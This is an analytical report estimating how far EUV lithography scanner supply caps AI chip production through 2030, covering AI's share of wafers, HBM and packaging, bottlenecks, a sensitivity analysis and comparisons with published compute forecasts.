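A scanner shortage doesn't necessarily limit AI chip output. If AI chips use a quarter of all logic wafers, their output can double with no increase in total wafers, as long as other customers take a third fewer. Scanners limit AI chips only when chipmakers need more scanners to raise total output and AI companies can no longer outbid other buyers for existing wafers.

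### AI's share in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm logic wafers in 2025, but over 90% of HBM by value and over 90% of CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining logic dies and HBM in one package.

Epoch AI inferred chip sales from company revenue and typical prices, then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. Fabs make the parts weeks before a finished chip ships, so it measured the supply of each part over a correspondingly earlier period. It used die sizes and yields to calculate how many wafers the chips required, and divided that number by its estimate of world supply. It based packaging supply on industry reports of TSMC's capacity, and HBM supply on Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market. Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and reported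 the median.

A later version of the model puts AI's share at 10% for logic, 87% for CoWoS and 90% for HBM, according to Epoch AI. The number of AI logic wafers hardly changed between versions, going from about 400,000 to 380,000. The logic share fell mainly because the later version has a larger world total, with quarterly figures that add up to 3.8 million wafers.

Both logic figures understate AI's share. Epoch AI leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, as well as the CPUs and networking chips that AI data centres need.

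The 90% figures are weaker evidence of scarcity than they look. Chipmakers produce HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI accelerators and similar chips, so AI's share would be high even if both were plentiful. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year, and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out.

Enverus's estimate of AI's share is about twice Epoch AI's, but the two use different measures. Enverus divides the EUV exposures of the whole "AI ecosystem" by all EUV exposures worldwide, including those for memory, and gets 20 to 25% for 2025, rising to about 30% by 2030. Epoch AI divides four companies' accelerator wafers by all 3 to 5 nm logic wafers.

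The accelerators' logic wafers took about 6 million exposures, at roughly 15 per wafer. That is 5 to 8% of the 76 to 129 million exposures made for 2025's products. For Enverus to be right, HBM and other AI chips must have taken another 9 to 26 million. If all of those were for HBM, at four per wafer, HBM used 11 to 32% of the world's DRAM wafers. The true share in 2025 was probably in the lower half of that range, since HBM takes 22 to 28% in 2026 by the calculation below, so Enverus's figure is plausible.

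### What reallocation can add

If AI uses 12% of logic wafers, giving it all of them would multiply its output by 1/0.12, or a little over eight. Spread over five years, that is growth of 53% a year. If total wafer capacity also grew 20% a year, AI's logic output would grow 83% a year for those five years, then 20% in the sixth.

AI can't get the whole eightfold gain, because each accelerator also needs memory. Memory makers can switch DRAM lines to HBM, but a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. The ratio could approach four with the HBM4 generation in 2026.

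SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free about 7% of all DRAM bits, equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. These figures imply that HBM accounts for almost 9% of DRAM bits. Because an HBM bit takes three to four times the wafer area of an ordinary DRAM bit, HBM uses 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers, and converting the freed capacity would yield only 20 to 27% more HBM. Switching every DRAM wafer to HBM would multiply HBM output by 3.6 to 4.5, but AI servers need ordinary DRAM too.

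Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins match or exceed those on contracted HBM, so AI chip designers would have to pay higher prices to get more HBM.

### How much was left in 2026?

Patel thinks AI has already taken nearly all the capacity it can from phones and PCs. In March 2026 he called further shifts "sort of impossible" and said Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Apple was long TSMC's most important customer, but its share of TSMC's revenue fell from a peak of 25% to 20% in 2025 (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*).

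SemiAnalysis's own figures from the same month show more room than that. The firm expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, their host CPUs and networking chips. Most of the rest in 2026 was for phones and other CPUs. Reallocating all the remaining wafers to AI could still have multiplied AI output on N3 by 1.7 in 2026, but by less than 1.2 in 2027, so Patel's claim was about a year early for this node.

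The change has been very fast. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four of Epoch AI's accelerator designers combined.

SemiAnalysis also calculated that if AI got a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers due to go into phones in 2026, about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs could be made. That is only six Rubins per wafer, while the die size and a 70% yield would give 24. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain the difference, but it may have included the wafers needed for the CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU, or assumed a much lower yield.

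At six Rubins per wafer, Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt would make about 350,000 Rubins, which leaves 2.8 kW for each. That is a reasonable amount of power, so his wafer count is at least consistent with his firm's other work. It also makes the lower estimate of 25,000 logic wafers per gigawatt less certain.

There seems to be no public figure for AI's share of N2. Patel said in March that the node was so far suitable only for mobile chips, although AMD plans to use it for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator. N2 provided 8% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Phone makers that move to N2 free N3 wafers for AI, but they also take up the new scanners at N2, so AI's share of the whole scanner fleet grows more slowly than its share of N3.

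TSMC's revenue shows the same pattern. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing rose from 57% to 68% of revenue and smartphones fell from 30% to 21%, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. Total revenue grew 41% in dollars, so phone revenue stayed almost flat at just under $10 billion a quarter. High-performance computing revenue grew 68% and accounted for about 95% of the total increase.

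This supports Haubert's view that AI grows mainly through added machines rather than by taking over existing ones. But if TSMC raised its prices, flat phone revenue means it sold fewer phone wafers. High-performance computing also includes more than AI (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

We estimate that AI uses roughly a third of all leading-edge logic wafers in 2026. TSMC's N3 capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce (2026). If it rose no further, N3 output for the year is about 1.9 million wafers, of which AI takes 1.1 million. We assume that Nvidia's Blackwell and other accelerators use another 350,000 wafers in the 5 nm class, slightly less than AI's total in 2025. That brings AI to about 1.45 million wafers, out of about 4.5 million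 worldwide if 5 nm output is unchanged and N2 adds a small amount.

Those logic wafers need about 27 million EUV exposures. HBM adds 18 to 28 million if it uses 22 to 28% of about 20 million DRAM wafers and each of those wafers needs four or five exposures. If an average of 360 scanners make 350,000 to 500,000 exposures each, AI's share of all exposures is between 25 and 44%. The top of the range is less likely because some HBM still comes from production lines without EUV. Even so, AI's share may already have reached the 30% that Enverus expects for 2030.

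| Capacity | AI's share | Largest possible gain from reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm logic wafers, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 10–12% | 8 to 10 times |
| EUV exposures, 2025 (Haubert) | 20–25% | 4 to 5 times |
| Leading-edge logic wafers, 2026 (estimate above) | about a third | 3 times |
| DRAM wafers, 2026 (from SemiAnalysis; HBM only) | 22–28% | 3.6 to 4.5 times |
| EUV exposures, 2026 (estimate above) | 25–44% | 2.3 to 4 times |
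| N3 wafers, 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| N3 wafers, 2027 (SemiAnalysis) | 86% | 1.2 times |

The gains in the last column assume that other customers get nothing. They also assume that capacity at one node can be used at another, though converting it takes time and work. TSMC plans to convert 5 nm capacity to N3, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). An N3 wafer takes about 20 exposures, compared with 15 for a 5 nm wafer, so scanners that served 100,000 wafers before the conversion can serve about 75,000 after it.

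### From packaging to cleanrooms

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. The four designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity that winter, then about 85% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded it. Meanwhile, HBM became scarcer, and their share of it rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis considered N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory close behind.

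Enverus still named packaging as the main near-term bottleneck in June 2026. TrendForce puts the CoWoS shortage at about 20% early in the year and 10% by the end, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026). SemiAnalysis says TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make, because packaging lines are useless without wafers. If so, packaging could stay in short supply without being the underlying limit.

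TSMC can't install more machines to make N3 wafers because it has run out of cleanroom space. Patel expects cleanrooms to be the biggest bottleneck in chip manufacturing in 2026 and 2027, and scanners to be the biggest by 2028 or 2029. Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space. They lost money in 2023, built almost no new fabs for several years, and won't have much new space until late 2027 or 2028. A fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

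TSMC's building plans fit these dates. According to the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網's summary *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), TSMC is moving machines into its second Arizona fab, which should start production in the third quarter of 2027. An additional N3 fab in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, and an N3 fab in Japan is also due in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. As these fabs open, the shortage of space should ease and demand for scanners should rise.

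### Do unmet orders mean that scanners already bind?

In October 2026 ASML announced that it would be unable to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. "Customers are asking us every single day to get more tools," its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a video (quoted in Jacob 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). Han Dieperink, whose firm Aureus owns ASML shares, told Khaleej Times that ASML "is now the bottleneck".

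ASML plans to raise prices in 2027 and 2028, so it benefits from appearing sold out. But it is also demanding down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Customers who make these payments probably want the machines, so duplicate or speculative orders are unlikely to make up most of the unmet demand.

TSMC, by contrast, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, and in October it kept its 2026 investment plan unchanged. This may be because TSMC is near the front of ASML's queue, in which case other chipmakers will run short first. Memory makers are competing for the same machines, so a scanner shortage could still limit AI chips by limiting the supply of HBM, even if TSMC gets every scanner it ordered.

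ASML's unmet orders show that new scanners are scarce, but chipmakers may not be using all the scanners they already have. A scanner takes more than a year from order to delivery, so today's orders are for fabs that will open later. A company can need 20 scanners for a new 2 nm fab while another company's scanners are idle, or while its own older ones aren't precise enough for the new node. In 2025 the average scanner made about 350,000 exposures, but it could probably have made 500,000 to 800,000 in a fully loaded fab.

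Chipmakers appear to have used up some of this slack since then. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some process steps to other fabs. Those fabs must have had spare machine time, although SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether any of it was on EUV scanners.

ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines also rose 19% in the third quarter. Chipmakers have little reason to pay to speed up a scanner that is often idle, so some fabs are probably already short of scanner capacity. CNA (2026) reports that Dassen expects upgrades and faster new models to add significantly to customers' capacity. These figures also cover DUV machines, and no chipmaker has published how heavily it uses its EUV scanners.

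ASML's shortfall in 2027 is compatible with Patel's date of 2028, because scanners take months to install and missed deliveries mostly reduce output the following year. Scanners could limit some chipmakers in late 2027 if their buildings are ready early. ASML's new buildings won't increase scanner supply before 2029, when the first phase of its Eindhoven expansion is due to open.

The date could slip if fabs open late or AI companies cut their spending. Jefferies analyst Janardan Menon sees financing and the supply of electricity for data centres as risks to ASML. He attributes the fall in ASML's valuation mainly to investors' doubts about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. If demand falls short of those expectations, chipmakers could reach 2030 with more scanners than they need.

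## Which assumptions change the ceiling most?

The level of the 2030 ceiling depends most on the share of scanner time used for AI chips, the number of exposures each scanner makes, and the number of wafers needed per gigawatt. Published values for each vary enough to change the ceiling by a factor of two or more, while ASML's current delivery plans change it by less than 10%. An input that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth depends on different assumptions.

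### One change at a time

In the base case, the 330 EUV scanners that ASML delivered by the end of 2025 make the chips produced in 2026, and the 700 it will have delivered by the end of 2029 make those produced in 2030. Each scanner makes 600,000 exposures a year, 30% of exposures go to AI chips, and every scanner stays in use. A gigawatt of AI chips takes 25,000 logic wafers with 20 exposures each and 170,000 DRAM wafers with 4.8 each, or about 1.3 million exposures in total.

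700 × 0.6 million × 0.30 / 1.3 million = 97 GW

The same formula gives 46 GW for 2026, so the ceiling grows by 21% a year. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the base case | 2030 level (GW a year) | Average yearly growth, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 21% |
| **Installed base:** 250 scanners at the end of 2025 | 86 | 25% |
| **Realised throughput:** 0.35 million exposures per scanner | 57 | 21% |
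| 0.8 million | 129 | 21% |
| 1.64 million | 265 | 21% |
| 0.6 million in 2026, rising 7% a year | 127 | 29% |
| **Exposures per wafer:** 25 for logic | 88 | 21% |
| Rising 6.6% a year for logic and 11% for DRAM | 68 | 10% |
| **Wafers per gigawatt:** 61,000 logic wafers | 63 | 21% |
| 60,000 DRAM wafers | 160 | 21% |
| Logic wafers falling 10% a year | 112 | 25% |
| **AI share:** 20% | 65 | 21% |
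| 100% | 323 | 21% |
| 30% in 2026, rising to 60% in 2030 | 194 | 44% |
| **Deliveries:** 85 a year from 2027 | 90 | 18% |
| 30% more every year after 2028 | 101 | 22% |
| 200 a year from 2028 | 122 | 28% |
| **Retirement:** 5% a year | 85 | 17% |
| 10% a year | 75 | 13% |

The base case keeps throughput and exposure counts constant because both are rising and their effects mostly cancel. With both trends included, the ceiling is 89 GW in 2030 and grows by 18% a year instead of 21%. Growth is slower mainly because of memory, where ASML expects exposures per wafer to rise faster than in logic.

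Trends matter more the further ahead one looks. In 2030, the ceiling in the row with rising throughput is 1.9 times the ceiling in the row with rising exposure counts. If those growth rates lasted ten years, the ratio would be almost five.

### Why constant errors cancel

Write the master formula for both years and divide one by the other:

A(2030) / A(2026) = [N(2030) / N(2026)] × [E(2030) / E(2026)] × [s(2030) / s(2026)] / [x(2030) / x(2026)]

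If the estimate of E is off by the same factor in both years, the growth rate doesn't change, because the factor cancels in the second bracket. The same holds for s and x. For example, Live in the Future assumes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, or 1.4 million exposures per scanner. Using that figure would raise the base case to 226 GW, but growth would still be 21%.

For a ceiling in operations per second instead of gigawatts, the formula also needs compute per wafer, c. With x now meaning exposures per wafer, and leaving memory aside, one year's growth is

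growth factor of compute = (1 + D / N − r) × growth factor of E × growth factor of s × growth factor of c / growth factor of x

Growth in the scanner fleet depends only on D, the year's deliveries, and r, the retirement rate. The ceiling in operations also depends heavily on number format. From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's compute per wafer grew by 45% a year in 8-bit arithmetic but by only 19% in 16-bit. If those rates continued, the ceiling would grow by 75% a year in 8-bit operations or 44% in 16-bit, with the same scanners.

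The installed base is one of three exceptions to the cancellation. Starting from 250 scanners instead of 330 lowers the level but raises the growth rate.

An error in part of x cancels out only if all parts grow at the same rate. If exposures per wafer rise as ASML expects, assuming 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt instead of 25,000 changes growth by about one percentage point, because it gives more weight to logic, where exposures per wafer rise more slowly.

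The last exception is a forecast that takes 2026 output from observation and the 2030 ceiling from the formula. A constant error affects only one end of that comparison, so it doesn't cancel. If the world makes 20 GW of AI chips in 2026, as Elon Musk claims, output must grow 48% a year to reach 97 GW in 2030. If the calculated ceiling could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the required growth could be anywhere from 25% to 76% a year.

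### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose that exposures per scanner could be wrong by a factor of 2.8 either way, wafers per gigawatt and the AI share by 2 each, exposures per wafer by 1.3, and the number of scanners by 1.2. If every error pushed the result in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 17, the product of all five. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, since some would push the result up and others down.

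Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(ln² 2.8 + ln² 2 + ln² 2 + ln² 1.3 + ln² 1.2) = √2.12 = 1.46

Converted back from logarithms, e^1.46 is 4.3. The ceiling of 97 GW could then be anywhere from 23 to 417 GW. (This assumes that the five ranges are equally cautious. If each has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so does the combined range, at least approximately.)

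Exposures per scanner account for half of the 2.12 total. Patel's figure and fernandovd's differ by a factor of 2.8, but evidence from working fabs rules out most of that gap. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 million exposures is a factor of about 1.3 either way. Using 1.3 instead of 2.8 reduces the combined factor to 2.9, which gives a range of 33 to 281 GW.

### When the errors are not independent

Errors in exposure count and scanner throughput can partly offset each other, because a fab that replaces two exposures with one usually has to use a higher dose. By the earlier estimates for the 3400C scanner, two exposures at 20 mJ/cm² take 42 seconds per wafer and one at 50 mJ/cm² takes 38, so the fab saves only about a tenth of the scanner time. A forecaster who uses the lower count with the old throughput would overstate the gain.

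Newer nodes need more exposures per wafer but also provide more compute. A Rubin wafer takes about 20 exposures, compared with 15 for a B200 wafer, and delivers 3.5 times the 8-bit compute. The inputs should all come from the same chip, because combining Rubin's exposure count with the B200's compute per wafer understates Rubin's compute per exposure by a factor of 3.5.

Other errors reinforce each other because they all depend on demand for AI chips. If demand is strong, AI companies outbid other buyers, fabs keep their scanners busy, ASML builds more machines and chipmakers keep old ones running, all of which raise the ceiling. Weak demand reverses these effects and lowers it.

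If the errors in AI share and exposures per scanner have an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the combined factor rises from 4.3 to 5.4. If the errors in exposures per scanner and exposures per wafer have that correlation instead, the factor falls to 3.9, because those two errors offset each other. Demand affects more of the inputs than dose does, so treating the errors as independent probably makes the range too narrow.

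Checking one estimate against another has the same problem. fernandovd warns that errors compound when many factors are multiplied, and so tests Musk's terawatt in four ways that are meant to be independent: silicon, lithography, packaging and capital. But the first three all start from 600 million GPUs, a number derived from the power of a single Nvidia rack. If that number is too high, so are all three estimates. Their agreement is good evidence that a terawatt is out of reach for now, but weak evidence for any particular number of scanners.

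### Physics, plans and prices

Only a few inputs have limits that no amount of money could change by 2030. These limits come from the optics, the resist, the wafer size and the acceleration of the scanner's stages. Patel puts the mask stage's acceleration at about nine times gravity.

Most of the other inputs are partly business decisions. Chipmakers decide how many layers to double-pattern, how long to keep old scanners and which customers get wafers. ASML decides how many scanners to build and, when they are scarce, who receives them. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC might get 38 of the 88 EUV scanners ASML delivers in 2027, although it needs about 45 (LaPedus 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Since TSMC makes most of the world's AI logic chips, that allocation could affect AI's share of exposures without changing the total number of scanners.

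ASML also has some control over assembly time. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, a scanner used to spend about 22 weeks in the company's clean rooms, and ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. At 65 scanners a year and 22 weeks each, about 28 are in assembly at any time. If each took 15 or 16 weeks, ASML could build 90 to 95 a year with the same number in assembly, enough for the 2027 plan of 85 but not for 110 in 2028. However, the 2026 figure may already include some of this improvement, and the parts still have to arrive on time.

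Parts production is harder to speed up. Patel divides the scanner into four main components: the light source from San Diego, the mask stage from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. He thinks each scanner has about 18 precision mirrors, so raising output from 65 scanners a year to 110 would require about 2,000 mirrors a year instead of 1,200. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. fernandovd says Zeiss needs several years to train a mirror specialist, and that for ASML to double its output, the German laser maker Trumpf and VDL, which makes mechanical modules, would also have to double theirs.

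Still, these suppliers can expand, even if slowly. Patel says they have not tried to expand massively because they don't believe AI companies' demand forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they want, but each company further down the chain plans for somewhat less, and some plan for half.

Buyers could pay for an expansion. Patel estimates that running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, and has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two- or three-year contracts on two-year-old chips. Tripling scanner prices would raise the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing capacity by only about 5%.

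So far ASML has charged much less than such buyers could afford. When the rated speed of its main model went from 160 to 220 wafers per hour, the price rose in proportion, according to the ASML earnings call, so customers paid about the same per exposure. The price increases that begin in 2027 will reflect the scanners' value to customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Higher prices can quickly change who gets the scanners, but they increase the number of scanners only if ASML and its suppliers use the money to expand, which takes years.

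High prices affect the other inputs faster. They can make it worthwhile to buy upgrades, keep old scanners running, move wafers from phones to AI, and relax designs so that they need fewer exposures. They could even bring back older nodes that don't need EUV, which Patel considers unlikely but possible if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use. Each older-node wafer would add little compute. A wafer of A100s, which TSMC made without EUV, has about a sixth of a Rubin wafer's 16-bit compute and a fourteenth of its 8-bit compute, and the chips would still need HBM.

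### Is "ceiling" the right word?

The case for calling scanner supply a ceiling is that it takes years to raise. Enverus argues that enough capital can provide power, land and cooling, but not more leading-edge wafers unless chipmakers install more EUV scanners. A scanner has to reach a fab by about the end of 2029 to add much to chip output in 2030, and before that its suppliers have to train people and build capacity. Even if ASML delivered 200 scanners in 2028 and another 200 in 2029, roughly the number Patel thinks AI companies' plans would require, the 2030 ceiling would rise by only 26%. No supplier has announced plans close to that scale.

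However, much of the limit reflects ASML's production plans, which the company changes when customers order more. By July 2026 it was considering making about as many scanners in 2028 as Patel had expected in March for the end of the decade. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* attributes the company's confidence to down payments customers had begun to make. By October its chief executive said "we have to do more", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven had begun the month before.

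Scanner output can also fall short of plans when demand is weaker than expected. ASML once planned to be able to build 90 Low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026, but it delivered 44 in 2025. Using the plan as a forecast would have overstated deliveries by about a factor of two.

The number of scanners can fairly be called a ceiling for 2027 and 2028, since it is too late to add many. For 2030, it is a ceiling only if ASML and its suppliers don't expand much beyond their present plans. For the mid-2030s, the term is misleading, because by then the number of scanners will depend mostly on how much customers are willing to order and how early.

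### What to measure first

The next table shows the combined uncertainty that would remain if we knew one input exactly. The middle column starts from the factor of 4.3. The last column starts from the factor of 2.9, which uses the narrower range for exposures per scanner.

| Input known exactly | Remaining factor, from 4.3 | Remaining factor, from 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per gigawatt | 3.6 | 2.2 |
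| AI share | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Exposures per scanner | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Exposures per wafer | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Installed base | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The most useful measurement would be the number of wafers needed per gigawatt, especially DRAM wafers. In the table, this assumption changes the ceiling as much as AI share does, but it depends on the specific product, so one careful count would settle it for that generation. Nvidia and its memory suppliers know this number. Outsiders could estimate it closely from the memory dies per package, the good dies per DRAM wafer and a clear definition of a gigawatt.

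AI's share of exposures is the next most important assumption, and the most important one for estimating growth. It should be measured repeatedly because it can double in a few years. Epoch AI already estimates AI's share of logic wafers and HBM for each quarter. Extending its method to CPUs, networking chips and the EUV layers of HBM would give the share used in the formula.

The number of exposures per scanner ranks third, though it would rank first for anyone who doubts the narrower range. ASML could update its running total from 2023, but an average wouldn't be enough, because the ceiling depends on how many exposures a busy scanner can do. It is hard to infer much without knowing how scanners spend their time, as an analysis on SemiWiki shows. It assumed about 250,000 production wafers a month and split scanner time into 5% production, 28% research and 67% idle. This implied 57 EUV exposures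 per wafer, about twice the highest credible count for any node. Some of the assumptions must be wrong, but the public data don't show which.

ASML does report the availability of its whole High-NA fleet, which was 84% in July 2026 according to Bits&Chips. The same figure for Low-NA scanners, and the share of available time they spend printing wafers for sale, would make it possible to distinguish slow scanners from idle ones.

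Exposures per wafer matter less for the level of the ceiling, but a yearly average for logic and DRAM would help predict growth. The installed base is already known well enough. Scanner orders and deliveries are still worth tracking for growth, and Haubert includes orders among five signals to check every quarter. But even a perfect record of deliveries would barely reduce the uncertainty in the level.

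## How do forecasts of AI compute use the ceiling?

Most forecasts of AI compute leave out scanners. They estimate chip supply from TSMC's plans for wafers and packaging, or predict that something else will run short first. Even so, the compute forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario implies that computing power will grow after 2027 at almost the same rate as scanner deliveries would allow, about 1.65 times a year.

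### Three sources of growth

The computing power of the AI chips made each year can grow in three ways:

growth in AI chip output = growth in wafers × growth in AI share × growth in compute per wafer

Each term is a yearly growth factor, so 1.22 means growth of 22%. For the next few years, reasonable values give

1.22 × 1.20 × 1.35 = 1.98

or about a doubling every year. The 22% is close to the growth in wafers that ASML's delivery plans allow through 2028. The 35% is a historical trend in computing power per unit of chip area. The 20% is an assumption, under which AI's share of leading-edge wafers would rise from a third in 2026 to 69% in 2030.

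Once AI's share stops rising, the middle factor becomes 1 and compute growth falls to 1.22 × 1.35 = 1.65 times a year. That rate depends on ASML raising its output again. If deliveries stay at 110 scanners a year, the fleet grows by only 16% in 2030. Wafer output grows by 11%, because each wafer also needs more exposures by then, and compute growth falls to 1.11 × 1.35 = 1.50 times a year.

Compute per wafer is the hardest factor to estimate. If it grew 19% a year, the H100-to-Rubin rate in 16-bit arithmetic, instead of 35%, the 1.98 would fall to 1.74 and the 1.65 to 1.45. At 45% a year, the H100-to-Rubin rate in 8-bit, they would rise to 2.12 and 1.77.

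The last factor in a gigawatt forecast is power per wafer, which grew only 6 to 13% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Gigawatts of new chips would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year while AI's share is rising, and 1.3 to 1.4 a year afterwards. This is why forecasts in gigawatts show slower growth than forecasts in operations, even for the same chips.

### Measured growth is faster

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sustaining that pace with the wafer and compute factors above would require AI's share of wafers to grow 52% a year. Starting from a third in 2026, the share would reach 100% in about two and a half years. The present pace could last until early 2029 at the latest, and only if other customers gave up all their wafers, which they won't.

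Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the stock of AI chips available to companies has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The 2.5 figure covers a different quantity and period, so the two don't contradict each other.

If output has doubled every year for a long time, the latest year's chips make up half of the stock, and the stock also doubles every year. When output growth changes, the stock's growth rate adjusts slowly. The table starts from a stock of 100 and a latest yearly output of 50, and ignores chips being retired.

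| Years after the change | Output, growing 1.65 times a year | Stock | Growth in stock | Constant output | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 183 | 83% | 50 | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 136 | 319 | 75% | 50 | 200 | 33% |
| 3 | 225 | 543 | 70% | 50 | 250 | 25% |
| 4 | 371 | 914 | 68% | 50 | 300 | 20% |

If scanner supply cut growth in AI chip output from 100% to 65% in a single year, the stock of chips would still grow 83% that year. Someone who watched only the stock could miss the slowdown for a year or two. Even if output stopped growing, AI companies would have three times as many chips after four years.

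A single company's compute can also grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold each year. Part of such growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and that share has a limit, as AI's share of wafers does.

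### Epoch AI's forecasts

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates wafer growth from TSMC's capital spending rather than from scanner supply. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. If spending growth rose to 50% a year, in line with TSMC's forecast for AI servers, the same ratio would give 27% more wafers a year. Epoch AI settled on a more cautious 5 to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers.

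It expected the output of AI processors to grow much faster, by 30 to 100% a year. At the time, the H100s planned for 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, so wafers were plentiful and the limits were packaging and HBM. The median forecast was that by 2030 there would be enough chips to devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100 in computing power.)

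The wafer part of the forecast now looks too low. Epoch AI projected 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers through 2030, with about 20% of them, or 2 to 7.4 million, going to data-centre GPUs. If output follows the growth that scanner deliveries allow, fabs will make about 38 million leading-edge wafers from 2025 to 2030 alone. If AI's share stays at a third from 2026 on, about 12 million of those wafers would go to AI, although that third includes CPUs and networking chips as well as GPUs.

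Epoch AI considered a case in which all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below went to GPUs, which would raise the computing power available for training roughly tenfold. That case is the closest in purpose to the scanner ceiling, but it still takes TSMC's expansion as given.

Two later Epoch AI publications differ on the outlook for compute growth. *AI in 2030*, from 2025, concludes that compute can keep growing exponentially to 2030, but lists a shortage of chips or energy among the main reasons it might not. (Google DeepMind commissioned the report, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*.) *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to complete. AI developers once needed only to rent a small amount of computing power, but further growth requires new data centres and more chip fabrication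 capacity. Adding fab capacity involves the same kind of delay that makes scanner supply hard to raise by 2030.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its revision

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, takes its supply estimates from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He multiplied a yearly growth factor of 1.35 for computing power per unit of chip area by one of 1.65 for the chip area produced.

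The 1.65 comes from packaging and HBM. Dean expected the raw capacity of both to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because the newer products are harder to make. He thought wafers were very unlikely to be a limit before 2028. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production in 2023. He calculated that even if accelerator output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that production by 2027.

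| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Yearly output (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data-centre power for the stock (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

AI has used more silicon than Dean expected. At 48 good chips per wafer, the 9 million H100-sized chips he expected in 2025 would take about 190,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 400,000, though part of that went into unsold inventory. AI's share of wafers has also risen much faster than he expected, so AI probably can't keep growing by taking wafers from other products for as long as he thought.

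Rubin falls short of Dean's forecast in 16-bit arithmetic, where he expected 6 PFLOPS and Nvidia specifies 4. But it beats the forecast on the measure he uses for H100-equivalents, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits and so counts 8-bit and 4-bit speed fully. On that measure a Rubin equals 8.8 H100s, or 4.4 per die, compared with the 2.5-fold gain per unit of area that he expected.

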